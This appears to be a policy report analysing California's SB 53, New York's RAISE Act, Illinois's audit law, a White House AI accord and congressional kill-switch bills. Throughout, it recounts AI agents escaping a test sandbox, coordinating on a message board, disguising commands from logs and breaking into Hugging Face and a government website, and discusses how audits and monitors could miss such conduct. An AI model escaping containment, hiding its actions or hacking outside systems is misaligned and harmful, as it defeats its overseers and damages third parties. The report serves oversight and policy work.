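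The law requires a large developer to comply with its own framework, and California's attorney general can sue if it doesn't. This gives legal force to promises like those made in Seoul in 2024, but it also gives companies a reason to promise less. Suppose one developer's framework commits it to cancel a contractor's login within 24 hours of the contract ending, and another's commits it to "appropriate access controls". If both leave old logins open for a month, the first has clearly broken its framework, while the second can argue that its controls were appropriate.

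California requires a framework to describe how a company "approaches" each topic, while New York asks for somewhat more, requiring it to describe "in detail" how the company "handles" each one. Neither state specifies how much detail is enough. Both states give a developer that materially changes its framework 30 days to publish the new version and a justification, so it could weaken a commitment and not explain why until a month later.

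Developers must also publish a transparency report when they release a new or substantially modified model. The report covers the model's intended uses and any general restrictions on them. Large developers must also summarize their risk assessments and the results, and describe the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A restricted release would normally require a report too, because the law counts supplying a model to a third party for use as deployment. Supplying it mainly for development or evaluation does not count, so a model used only by staff and testers does not need a public report.

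Developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but the law exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. A developer that reasonably but mistakenly believed its sandbox was sealed could publish that belief without breaking the law. Developers may also redact trade secrets and security details, but they must keep the unredacted text for five years. An investigator could later compare that text with what the company did.

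### Confidential summaries of internal use

SB 53 covers models that a developer never sells, unlike Executive Order 14409 and possibly the EU AI Act. Every three months, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. The developer can choose another reasonable schedule if it informs the office in writing.

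These summaries give the state information it would otherwise lack, but they depend on what the company has chosen to assess. They may also arrive too late to help in a fast-moving incident. At OpenAI, less than two months passed between the first sighting of an agents' message board in late May and the end of the attack on Hugging Face on 13 July, so the whole sequence could have fallen between two quarterly summaries.

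### What counts as a critical safety incident

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lists four kinds of "critical safety incident", and New York adopted the same list.

| The statute's definition | A failure it would leave out |
|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to model weights, or changing or stealing them, that "results in death or bodily injury" | A foreign intelligence service copies the weights, but nobody has been hurt yet |
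| "Harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk" | An agent's cyberattack costs a hotel chain $40 million |
| "Loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury" | An agent escapes its sandbox and reads another company's files |
| A model "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer to subvert the controls or monitoring", outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk" | A contractor shares a login with strangers, who use the model for weeks |

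Only the last kind of incident can occur without death, injury or catastrophic harm, and it requires the model to deceive its developer. When people get around an access control and nobody is hurt, the developer does not have to report it. Outsiders' access to Claude Mythos Preview through a vendor's system would therefore almost certainly not have met the definition.

The omission of stolen weights is the most serious gap, because a state has good reason to want to know about a theft immediately. Under the EU's Code of Practice, a developer should report a theft within five days of learning of it. In California and New York, the developer can wait until the theft has led to an injury, and by then it may have no way of knowing that its model was involved.

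The definition also weakens the emergency rule. Both states give a developer 24 hours to warn a suitable authority once it learns that a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But if thieves took a model's weights and were about to use them in an attack on a hospital, the theft would not yet be a critical safety incident. Read literally, SB 53 requires a warning only after the first injury, unless the model's own deception qualifies as a critical safety incident. A responsible company would surely call the police sooner.

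It is unclear how the deception clause applies to company tests. A prosecutor could argue that the exception for tests does not apply to the exercise behind the Hugging Face breach, because that exercise was designed to elicit hacking, not deception of OpenAI. The state would still have to show that the deception demonstrated a materially higher risk of catastrophe, and SB 53 gives no method for measuring that.

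The legislature could add the theft of model weights and agents' break-ins to other organisations' systems without losing the main benefit of a narrow definition, which is that it protects officials from a flood of trivial reports. Both are much rarer than ordinary malfunctions, and a company can usually recognise them without judging how likely a catastrophe has become.

### Employees who report a danger

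Employees may see failures that their company does not report. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the full statute in a database of AI laws, includes protections for whistleblowers. A frontier developer may not punish a "covered employee" for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible colleague about a violation of SB 53 or about a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The developer also may not use a contract to prevent such reports.

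Large developers must provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who makes a report, and brief officers and directors every quarter. They do not have to brief an officer who is accused in the report. A security engineer who is dismissed after reporting a danger must show that her report probably contributed to the dismissal. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her anyway.

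This protection covers fewer people than critics wanted. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened the safeguards. Only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents qualify. Someone who works on billing software and finds evidence of stolen weights would not, and the definition does not mention contractors.

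California's general whistleblower law still protects other employees who report violations of SB 53, so "illusion" is too strong a word. The gap mainly affects employees who see a danger that breaks no law. Such dangers could include many access failures, because SB 53 defines an incident so narrowly.

The whistleblower chapter has its own, slightly wider definition, which also includes unauthorised access to weights that damages property. Someone whose job is to prevent such damage can therefore be a covered employee even though the company would not have to report it. The RAISE Act has no whistleblower chapter.

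### New York's registration and penalties

New York's legislature passed a stronger version of the RAISE Act in 2025, but Governor Kathy Hochul wanted to rewrite it to resemble California's law. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that, in a compromise, legislators accepted most of California's language but won a much shorter deadline for incident reports. Hochul signed the final amendments on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

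New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* creates an office, now called the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), within the state's Department of Financial Services. Large developers must register with the office by 1 January 2027 through a portal that is already open. Each must file a disclosure statement that gives its business names, addresses and three contact people. A privately held company must also list everyone who owns at least 5% of it or has done so in the past five years. Developers must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if important details change.

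DIGIT will publish a list of registered developers, without their contact details, and charge those developers for the scheme's running costs. The Act gives the office no grounds for refusing to register a developer whose models it considers unsafe, so registration isn't a licence.

Large developers must also send summaries of their assessments of internal use to DIGIT. The National Law Review reports that, under current guidance, these are due within 30 days after the end of each calendar quarter. A developer may ask for a different schedule, but unlike in California, DIGIT must agree to it.

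The two states punish violations as follows.

| Violation by a large developer | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Missing or inadequate documents, false statements, unreported incidents, or failure to follow its own framework | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each later one |
| Failure to file a disclosure statement or correct false information in it | No such duty | $1,000 a day, after notice and a hearing |

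These fines are small for the companies most likely to pay them. A developer with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes, and it would owe $365,000 for going a full year without registering in New York. The fines could add up if a court treated each model or missed report as a separate violation, but neither statute defines how to count violations. A public lawsuit might worry a developer more than the fine, especially if the company had to produce its internal records.

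In both states, only the attorney general can sue for the larger penalties. New York's attorney general announced an AI enforcement unit on 17 November 2026. The unit won't automatically receive what developers tell DIGIT, because the Act only requires DIGIT to consider passing on incident reports and summaries. If an AI agent breaks into a company's systems, the company cannot sue under either law, though it could still bring an ordinary negligence claim.

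New York is also building some capacity to check what companies submit. The Paypers reports that a new centre at Binghamton University, with $55 million in donations and capital, will evaluate advanced AI systems and help DIGIT review safety frameworks. California's law doesn't provide for a comparable centre. But the RAISE Act doesn't give DIGIT or the centre a right to demand an unreleased model, so they would need the developer's agreement to test one. DIGIT can make rules and, after an incident, ask for more information, so New York might be able to strengthen its oversight without passing another law.

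### When the reporting clocks start

| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | DIGIT |
| Ordinary deadline | 15 days | 72 hours |
| When the time starts | When the developer discovers the incident | When the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe so |
| Deadline if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours after discovering this, to the police or another suitable authority | Same |

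Suppose that on 1 March 2027 an AI agent escapes its developer's control, disrupts a hospital's computers and injures a patient. On 3 March the developer's staff find logs strongly suggesting that their model was responsible, and on 12 March an investigation confirms it. New York would require a report by 6 March, because the logs would support a reasonable belief that an incident had occurred. In California the developer could argue that it discovered the incident only on 12 March and had until 27 March to report. Route Fifty likewise interprets California's law as requiring a report only once an incident has definitely taken place.

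The deadline in the example moves by three weeks, and more than a third of that shift comes from the different starting point. New York's rule also makes it harder for a company to delay reporting by prolonging its investigation. The rule could in theory lead to some mistaken reports, but both states let developers amend a report later, so an early mistake should not matter much.

Neither clock starts until the developer knows something, so both share the weakness of the EU's deadlines when a company monitors its agents poorly.

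Federal rules could eventually replace some of these state requirements. Each state office may accept federal reporting rules that are at least as strict as its state's, and developers could then meet the state's reporting requirements by following the federal rules. New York would still receive a copy of each report, but California's law does not require one. Congress could also override state laws, as some pending bills propose.

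### The first year in California

After eleven months, the most visible results of SB 53 are documents. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists 12 companies that have published safety policies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia. The list is not a record of filings under SB 53, and the law may not cover all 12 companies. The legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that the major developers were already publishing frameworks voluntarily, so the law's main contribution has been to make it illegal for large developers to ignore their frameworks.

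The number of incidents developers have reported is not public. SB 53 exempts incident reports, whistleblower reports and summaries of internal use from the state's public records law. From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce a yearly report with anonymised, combined information on critical safety incidents. The attorney general must do the same for whistleblower reports.

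As of early December, California does not appear to have announced any penalties under SB 53. The closest step to enforcement is Attorney General Rob Bonta's investigative subpoena to OpenAI. The lack of penalties is weak evidence that developers have complied, because the public cannot see most of what they file and SB 53 does not provide for inspections. Officials could also be investigating a company without having announced it.

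The first yearly report may also be misleading. In 2026, agents from several developers broke into outside systems, but as far as anyone knows they didn't kill or injure anyone. If developers read the definition of a critical safety incident narrowly, the state could report none in a year with dozens of serious incidents. That would be a problem for a law meant to give policymakers better evidence.

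### Whether companies' own accounts are enough

Critics doubted that anyone would verify what developers disclosed. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) predicted that enforcement would depend on press reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's own suspicions. The events of 2026 largely support this prediction. Bonta's subpoena followed a breach that Hugging Face and OpenAI had already made public, and there is no sign that an SB 53 filing alerted him to it.

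Stanford Law School objects that the law requires companies to disclose what they intend to do, but not to show that they have done it. This is a fair description of the frameworks, but less so of the transparency reports, which must summarise the results of risk assessments. But the state has no independent test to compare those results against. Illinois has tried to address this by requiring outside audits.

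The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) is more favourable, although the think tank is generally wary of regulation. It compares California, New York and Illinois and finds that all three have built their laws around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. It calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" because the technology changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up.

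That argument works well for technical methods, since a rule written in 2024 on how to isolate an AI agent would probably have been out of date by the summer of 2026. It is a weaker reason to keep the reporting duties narrow, because a requirement to report stolen weights or a break-in at another company would not become obsolete when developers changed their methods.

Singer and colleagues also treat SB 53 as a first step. They want California to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models and ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. They raise a newer problem as well, that AI systems may take over AI research and improve themselves very quickly. If that happened, a quarterly summary could describe a model that the company had already replaced.

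### Proposals to strengthen SB 53

OpenAI asked for a stricter law on 22 August, a month after it disclosed the Hugging Face breach. It wants California to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. It also proposed stronger protections against models that get around a developer's internal controls.

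Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* calls this a reversal because OpenAI had opposed the bill in 2024, but SB 53 was not introduced until January 2025. Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados* is more careful. In August 2025, OpenAI wrote to Newsom asking for state rules that matched federal and international ones. The letter did not mention SB 53, so "change of emphasis" is a better description.

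Developers cannot report incidents they haven't noticed, and compulsory monitoring would address that problem. Monitoring alone would not oblige them to report a break-in that injured nobody. To require such reports, the legislature would also have to change the definition of a critical safety incident.

On 18 November California published much broader recommendations for AI safety legislation to close what it called a federal oversight "gap". Varona (2026) reports that they include safety and security standards, ongoing oversight of developers, and ways for the state to respond to emergencies. All three would go beyond SB 53, under which developers set their own standards and the state mostly waits for their reports. Common standards, for example, would prevent a developer from reducing its legal risk by writing a vague framework.

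The legislature would have to pass a bill to make the recommendations law. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so his successor would decide whether to sign it. An emergency power would also depend on wider reporting duties, since officials can act quickly only if they learn of stolen model weights or an escaped agent before anyone is hurt.

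## Outside audits: Illinois, California and the White House accord

Under California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, large developers describe their own controls, and neither law requires an outsider to check those descriptions. An Illinois law from July 2026 will require a yearly outside check from 2028. In September, California passed two laws on who may carry out such checks, and six companies promised President Trump they would work with outside auditors. No audit under any of these arrangements appears to be public yet.

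### How an audit would work

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets out the most detailed plan for such audits. Auditors would see information that the company does not publish and examine how it uses models it never releases to customers. The lead author works at the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which wants audits to be compulsory. Several co-authors work for organisations that already test models, and some of those organisations might be paid to carry out audits.

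An auditor would start by listing the company's claims about who can use its models, what its safeguards block and how closely its staff watch. Most of these claims would come from the safety framework and other published documents. Some would be too vague to test. If a framework promises "appropriate" monitoring, the auditor has to get the company to say what that means, or report that nobody can check it. For clearer claims, the work might look like this:

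| Claim | What the auditor needs to see | Possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Only approved customers can use a restricted model | Approval records and the server's own list of active accounts | Match every account to an approval, then try to sign in with a cancelled one |
| Classifiers block dangerous requests | The model as sold and the version without safeguards | Send known jailbreaks to both and compare the answers |
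| Staff respond quickly to serious alerts | Alerts, reviewers' notes and the time of each step | Trigger an alert at three in the morning and time the response |
| Test agents cannot reach the internet | Network settings and connection records | Try to contact an outside server from inside the sandbox |

Checking that a policy exists is much easier than checking that it works. Suppose a developer claims that staff need a manager's approval to use a model without safeguards, and that each approval expires after 90 days. One auditor reads the policy, confirms that an executive signed it and looks at the approval form. A second auditor uses the server's records to list every account that used the model in the last quarter. Of the 212 accounts, 198 have a current approval. Nine belong to employees whose approval has expired, four are automated accounts that AI agents use, and one belongs to a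 contractor who left in the spring. The first auditor would have passed this company, and the second would have too if she had taken the list of users from the company's approval spreadsheet instead of the server.

Monitoring needs a different kind of test, because logs record what the company caught but not what it missed. With the agreement of one or two senior managers, the auditor could hide 60 simulated misuse sessions in ordinary traffic. A system that misses 5% of such sessions would catch all 60 only about 4.6% of the time (0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.046), so if staff catch every one, the auditor can be about 95% confident that they miss fewer than 5%. This applies only to misuse that resembles the planted sessions, and a clever attacker would use a different method.

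The auditor then gives an opinion on each claim and explains the evidence for it. Brundage and colleagues want companies to be able to correct factual errors first, but not to influence the conclusions. The board, executives and, in some cases, regulators would receive the full report. Customers, insurers and the public would get a summary or a redacted version.

### How much the auditor can see

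Most outside assessments today use only public information and products that anyone can buy, according to Brundage and colleagues. Developers that grant more access usually do so under private contracts and can influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. OpenAI had this kind of influence over the outside investigation of the Hugging Face breach.

The paper proposes four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. At the first level, which the paper calls the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company gives them, and their findings mostly cover one system. At the second, auditors use more confidential information, rely less on the company's statements, and examine risks across the whole organisation. The paper recommends the first level for frontier AI in general and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.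 At the fourth level, auditors could rule out any deception by the company that would materially affect their findings. Nobody can yet carry out an audit at the third or fourth level.

Depending on the level, auditors might need to examine a model's internal workings and training, review the company's use of computing power and records of its decisions, and interview staff. Interviews are especially useful for checking access controls because staff may know about practices that no policy document will mention, such as a whole team sharing one login to avoid a slow approval system.

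A company could deceive its auditor, but it could also mislead the auditor by accident. Agents disguised some of their commands in the July breach, so logs handed over in good faith could still be misleading.

### Illinois SB 315

Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 in early July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) identifies Illinois as the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI*, most of the law copies California's and New York's, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, except for the audit duty, which begins a year later.

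The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* covers the same large developers as SB 53, based on the same revenue and computing power thresholds. Each developer must hire an auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies, whichever is later. The Act sets no deadline for finishing the audit. The duty to have a framework under Illinois law also starts on 1 January 2028, so an auditor hired that month would have almost no record of compliance to examine. The first useful reports may not appear until 2029.

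The auditor must say whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the part of the Act on frameworks and transparency. That part requires a developer to follow its own framework, so the auditor has to check what the company did as well as what it wrote. It also forbids materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so if a developer has assured the public that its test agents cannot escape, the auditor has a reason to examine the sandbox.

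The audit does not cover the duty to report incidents, which is in a different part of the Act. An auditor would look at incident reporting only through the framework, which must describe how the developer identifies and responds to critical safety incidents. Illinois also uses California's narrow definitions of catastrophic risk and critical safety incidents. If a contractor shared a login with strangers, it would matter to the auditor only if the developer had committed in its framework to controls that should have prevented it. A developer with a vague framework can therefore pass the audit more easily, which gives developers another reason to commit to little.

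Besides a finding on compliance, the report must describe and explain any material deviations and recommend improvements where appropriate. It must assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible for them have enough authority. It must also name the people who took part in the audit, disclose their conflicts of interest, describe the methods and the kinds of information they reviewed, and carry the lead auditor's signature.

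The developer must give the auditor "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it has published. An auditor could argue that these materials include logs. The phrase less clearly covers interviews or a live test, such as signing in with a cancelled account. An auditor who wants such tests can cite another clause, which requires audits to follow generally accepted standards and best practices, but few such standards exist yet for frontier AI. The Act would permit an audit at the second assurance level that Brundage and colleagues describe, but does not clearly require one.

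Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy on its website and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general. Both can request access to the report, but the Act lets the developer redact what it shows them. This limit is strange, because the Act already exempts unredacted audit reports from freedom of information requests, so officials could read the full text without exposing the trade secrets and security details that justify redacting the public copy. Under the current law, the attorney general might have to sue before seeing the most important pages. The developer must keep the full report while the model is in use and for five years afterwards.

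A developer that does not have an audit performed, or does not follow its framework, faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million, and up to $3 million for later violations. An unfavorable audit is not a violation, but the attorney general could use it to identify violations. The Act does not penalize auditors for careless work.

SB 315 also lets developers choose to comply with a designated federal standard instead. Illinois can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document if its requirements are at least as strict as the state's and include equivalent outside audits. A developer that chooses the federal standard violates Illinois law if it breaks that standard. A federal guidance document with no penalties of its own could therefore become enforceable in Illinois, but only against companies that had chosen it.

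### California's rules for auditors

Two California laws signed in September 2026 deal with the people who perform audits. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* explains that SB 813 directs the state's Government Operations Agency to convene working groups that will set standards and procedures for "independent verification organizations". AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors and bars anyone not on it from offering or conducting an AI audit.

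With a register, customers can identify auditors and the state can remove those who misbehave. Registration does not show that an auditor can test a frontier model unless the state makes competence a condition of entry. The working groups' standards could supply that condition, so they will largely determine whether registration is evidence of competence.

Neither law clearly gives a developer a legal benefit for using a registered auditor. A state could offer one, for instance by letting a company sued for negligence present a good audit as evidence that it took reasonable care. That would encourage developers to hire auditors, but also to look for lenient ones, and an injured person would have to argue against a report the defendant had paid for.

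Illinois requires an auditor with "demonstrated competence" but has no list of approved firms, so a developer could use an auditor's registration in California to help show that its choice was reasonable. Several large developers have their headquarters in California, so much of the audit work for Illinois would probably take place there, and auditors doing that work may have to register anyway. A bank or an insurer may also trust a report more if it comes from a firm that California can remove from its register.

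The ban on unregistered audits could do some harm if the state defines an audit broadly. The three researchers who investigated the Hugging Face breach, for example, might have needed to register before starting. Academics who publish jailbreaks might face the same requirement. The state could avoid this by limiting the ban to paid opinions that customers or regulators are meant to rely on.

Virginia may go further and license auditors. A 2026 law, HB 797, required a legislative commission to recommend how to do so, and the Transparency Coalition expects legislators to consider a bill early in 2027.

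### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI in general. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes the text at length. The companies agreed to four "layers of controls and audits":

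- internal controls that monitor models' abilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended) during training and deployment, and ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways";
- an internal team that checks whether these controls work and ensures that the company fixes any problems;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls;
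- an independent committee of the board of directors that oversees the work and receives reports from the internal teams and the outsiders.

In some ways the accord gives auditors a better brief than Illinois does. The external auditor has to assess whether controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended", as the second auditor did in the example of the 212 accounts. The accord also covers training and explicitly mentions hacking, without requiring deaths or a billion dollars in losses. An auditor following it in June would have had good reason to ask about the message boards that OpenAI's agents were using.

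The board committee could also be important, because an auditor who reports only to the managers in charge of safety answers to the people whose work she has just criticised. Outside directors can ask why a problem from the last report hasn't been fixed, although they also have a duty to the company's shareholders and may not want bad news to spread.

The accord covers access in much less detail. Its controls concern what models can do and how they behave, so an auditor could fulfil the commitment without checking which customers or contractors can log in. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the document sets up no common auditor or single testing method. The companies will meet to agree on standards themselves. None of the four layers requires a company to publish the auditor's findings or show them to the government.

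The accord has no legal force. Trump called it "morally binding", and the text says that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, welcomes the document as in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation but finds that it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. He works for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that usually prefers private standards to official ones.

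The Federal Trade Commission could still sue a company for deception if it falsely told customers that an independent auditor had checked its monitoring. That case would be harder to make against a company that signed the accord and then quietly hired no auditor, because customers would have to have relied on the signature in some way that mattered to them.

### The Super Intelligence Force and its deadline

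On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a federal task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. AFP's *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026) reports that Clayton is a long-time Wall Street lawyer with no background in the technology industry. He has some knowledge of auditing from chairing the Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees the body that inspects the auditors of American public companies. The other members include Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission and Emil Michael, the undersecretary of defense for research and engineering.

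El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?* reports that Trump said he had formed the group following the accord, but that nothing released by then gave it a role in enforcing the companies' promises. The group's main task was to review AI's risks and existing laws and make recommendations within 120 days, by about 1 February 2027. Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'* cites a Wall Street Journal report that the group's charter calls for addressing threats from AI without overregulation. Clayton had told CNBC on 30 September that existing consumer protection and product liability laws could deal with the harms.

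By 17 October he sounded more like a regulator. In a television interview reported in MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*, he said that a company whose product hacks a website is responsible for the hack, and that the task force was considering mandatory incident reports. He referred to a case in which Anthropic's agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during tests between May and August. He also said the government had to make sure the accord's commitments led to action.

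The 31 December deadline for hiring outside auditors, which Hashim and colleagues reported on 4 December, seems to have followed from this. No order or letter setting the deadline appears to be public, so it is hard to say whether it is an instruction or a request, which companies it covers, or what happens to a company that misses it. On the same day, AP still described the accord as voluntary. It is also unclear which companies, if any, have named an auditor.

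A company can sign an audit contract by the end of December without letting the auditor see anything important. The contract's terms would reveal far more than the auditor's name, especially whether the auditor may test controls without warning, which internal models it may examine and whether it may publish its conclusions. The task force could ask for those terms without any new law, and a company that had promised the president an independent assessment would find it awkward to refuse.

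The task force has no obvious power to punish developers that refuse, but few may want to risk refusing after the June export controls.

### Auditors paid by the companies they audit

In Illinois the developer chooses and pays its auditor. To limit the conflict of interest, the Act bars either side from having a financial interest in the other and bars the developer from making payment depend on the result. These rules prevent the most blatant abuses, but nothing in the Act stops a developer from replacing a strict auditor with a more lenient one the following year. An auditor with only three or four possible clients in the world would therefore have reason to be lenient.

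The Transparency Coalition argues that auditors risk their reputation, citing Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's accounts and collapsed as a result. The example also shows that this risk can fail to deter an auditor, since Andersen had a great deal to lose and approved the accounts anyway.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial relationships, and they propose waiting periods for people who move between developers and audit firms. They also want standard contract terms, so that companies cannot shop around for a lenient auditor, and an urgent search for other ways to pay auditors. A state agency could, for example, assign the auditor and charge the developer. Illinois would need a new power to do this, but not a new kind of fee, because it already plans to bill large developers for the cost of administering the Act.

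The paper also recommends an "auditor of auditors" modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, a non-profit body that sets rules for the firms auditing American public companies and can punish firms that break them. An AI version could withdraw a careless auditor's accreditation, which would fill the gap in the Illinois law. California's register could be a start if the state checks the quality of audits as well as the names of auditors.

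### Few qualified firms

A good audit of a frontier developer requires expertise in machine learning, computer security and corporate governance. Few organisations have all three, and many people with the technical experience gained it at the companies they would audit. Illinois lets a firm qualify by "employing or contracting with" experts in the safety of frontier models, so a large accounting firm could supply the procedures and hire a small research group for the technical work. Brundage and colleagues similarly suggest subcontracting and consortia, along with a tiered accreditation programme.

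The shortage is a reasonable argument for starting in 2028, as Illinois does, and a reason to doubt what companies can arrange by 31 December 2026. If six or more developers all hire auditors in the same month, some will get inexperienced firms. But a requirement also creates demand, and accounting firms or security companies are unlikely to train specialists unless they expect clients. Tam lists independent audits among the measures in several bipartisan bills in Congress, so the demand may grow.

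### Trade secrets

Developers have good reasons to limit what auditors take away. An auditor who copies the description of a monitoring system could show attackers how to avoid it, and details of a training method could be worth billions to a competitor. Illinois therefore allows a developer to forbid copying and note-taking, and to require auditors to work on its premises and maintain confidentiality.

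Each of these precautions is sensible, but a developer that used all of them could make the audit nearly impossible, because an auditor cannot match 212 accounts to their approvals from memory. A better arrangement would let auditors keep notes and working files on a secure computer inside the company, where they could consult the files but not remove them. The law would also need someone to settle disputes, since in Illinois the developer decides which security rules to impose and the auditor's only real remedy is to complain in the report.

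Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive information to only part of the audit team, under a strict agreement. They also suggest that AI systems could summarise or analyse material too sensitive for the auditors to see directly. This could save a lot of time when there are millions of pages of logs. But the investigators of the July breach relied on a model that had taken part in it, so an auditor should at least use a model from a different developer and check a sample of its work by hand.

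### Models that change between audits

An audit describes a company at one point in time, and Brundage and colleagues warn that it can be out of date within days or weeks. For example, an auditor might test a classifier in March and find that it works well. The developer might then release a new model in April and loosen the classifier in May because customers complain about refusals. Under Illinois law, the March report can stay on the website, unchanged, until the next one replaces it.

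The paper proposes attaching conditions to audit findings, so that a finding lapses when its conditions no longer hold. The March opinion, for example, might have applied only to a named model with a named version of the classifier, in which case it would have expired in April. A new release or a serious incident would trigger a new review, and software would monitor the settings that change most often. Yearly visits would then be enough for matters that change more slowly, such as whether the security team has the authority to stop a test.

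This would cost more, and a developer that updates its products every week could reasonably object to a review after each update. Reviews would have to be limited to changes that affect a safeguard or add a dangerous ability. If the company decides which changes to report, the auditor again has to rely on the company's word, so the contract should give the auditor direct access to the record of changes.

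## Bills in Congress: licences, correction orders and shutdown powers

Congress has not passed a law on how frontier developers control access or monitor use, so federal officials have relied on voluntary agreements, export controls and private requests. Four pending proposals would give them statutory powers. The table lists the proposals roughly from the least power granted to the most.

| Proposal | Who is covered | Reports and tests | Who acts | What the government could order |
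|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Systems that cost over $100 million to train and earned at least $500 million in the previous year | Incident reports within 15 days | Department of Homeland Security | A slowdown or shutdown |
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | Developers of models trained with over 10²⁶ operations, with more duties for richer companies | Incident reports within 72 hours, yearly audits, continuous outside assessment of the largest developers | Commerce Department | Temporary limits on a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk |
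| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Frontier models | Government tests before internal use and before release | Commerce Department, including CAISI | A halt in an emergency, a blocked release, limits on the pace of development |
| MONITOR Act | Advanced models | Tests by independent organisations | A new regulator in the Commerce Department | Nothing is released without its approval |

### The AI Kill Switch Act

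Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced H.R. 9917 on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. The bill would require companies to keep the technical ability to restrict, slow, suspend or shut down their most powerful systems. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), Homeland Security would have to write the rules within 90 days. The department could order a slowdown or shutdown after consulting the Commerce Department and intelligence officials.

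The bill measures training costs at American cloud prices, so its coverage changes with the market. At an assumed price of $3 per chip per hour, a model trained on 16,000 chips for 90 days would cost about $104 million and be covered. At $2.50, the same model would cost about $86 million and not be covered. A threshold based on the number of operations used in training would not depend on prices.

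Fines could reach $2 million for each day of a violation and $20 million for each day a company ignored an emergency order. A system that barely meets the revenue test earns about $1.4 million a day, so even the ordinary fine could exceed its revenue. A developer with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in about $55 million a day and could afford to defy an order for a while, though few companies would want to do so publicly.

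The bill might not have applied to the breach that prompted it. It covers only incidents that occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and the breach began in a structured test of hacking ability. The government could argue that the test ended when the agents left their sandbox. But the bill is also limited to systems that a company offers to others, and most of the agents ran on a model that OpenAI never planned to release.

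The testing exclusion has a sensible purpose, because testers deliberately provoke dangerous behaviour and Homeland Security doesn't need a report each time they succeed. Congress could keep that benefit by excluding only incidents that stay inside the test environment. It would also have to extend the bill to unreleased models.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute doubts that the government could use such a power quickly enough to stop a cyberattack. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), he also warns of "a sort of false baseline of safety", in which companies do only the legal minimum. His first objection is stronger. OpenAI did not know that its agents had attacked Hugging Face until a week after the attack ended, so no official could have ordered it to stop them. The second objection applies more to detailed safety standards than to an off-switch requirement,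 which leaves companies free to compete on everything else.

### The FRONTIER Act

Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) on the same day as the Kill Switch Act. It would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security and divide developers into three tiers. *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (Office of Lori Trahan, 2026) defines a "large" developer as one with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending on AI development over three years. A "very large" developer is one with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending.

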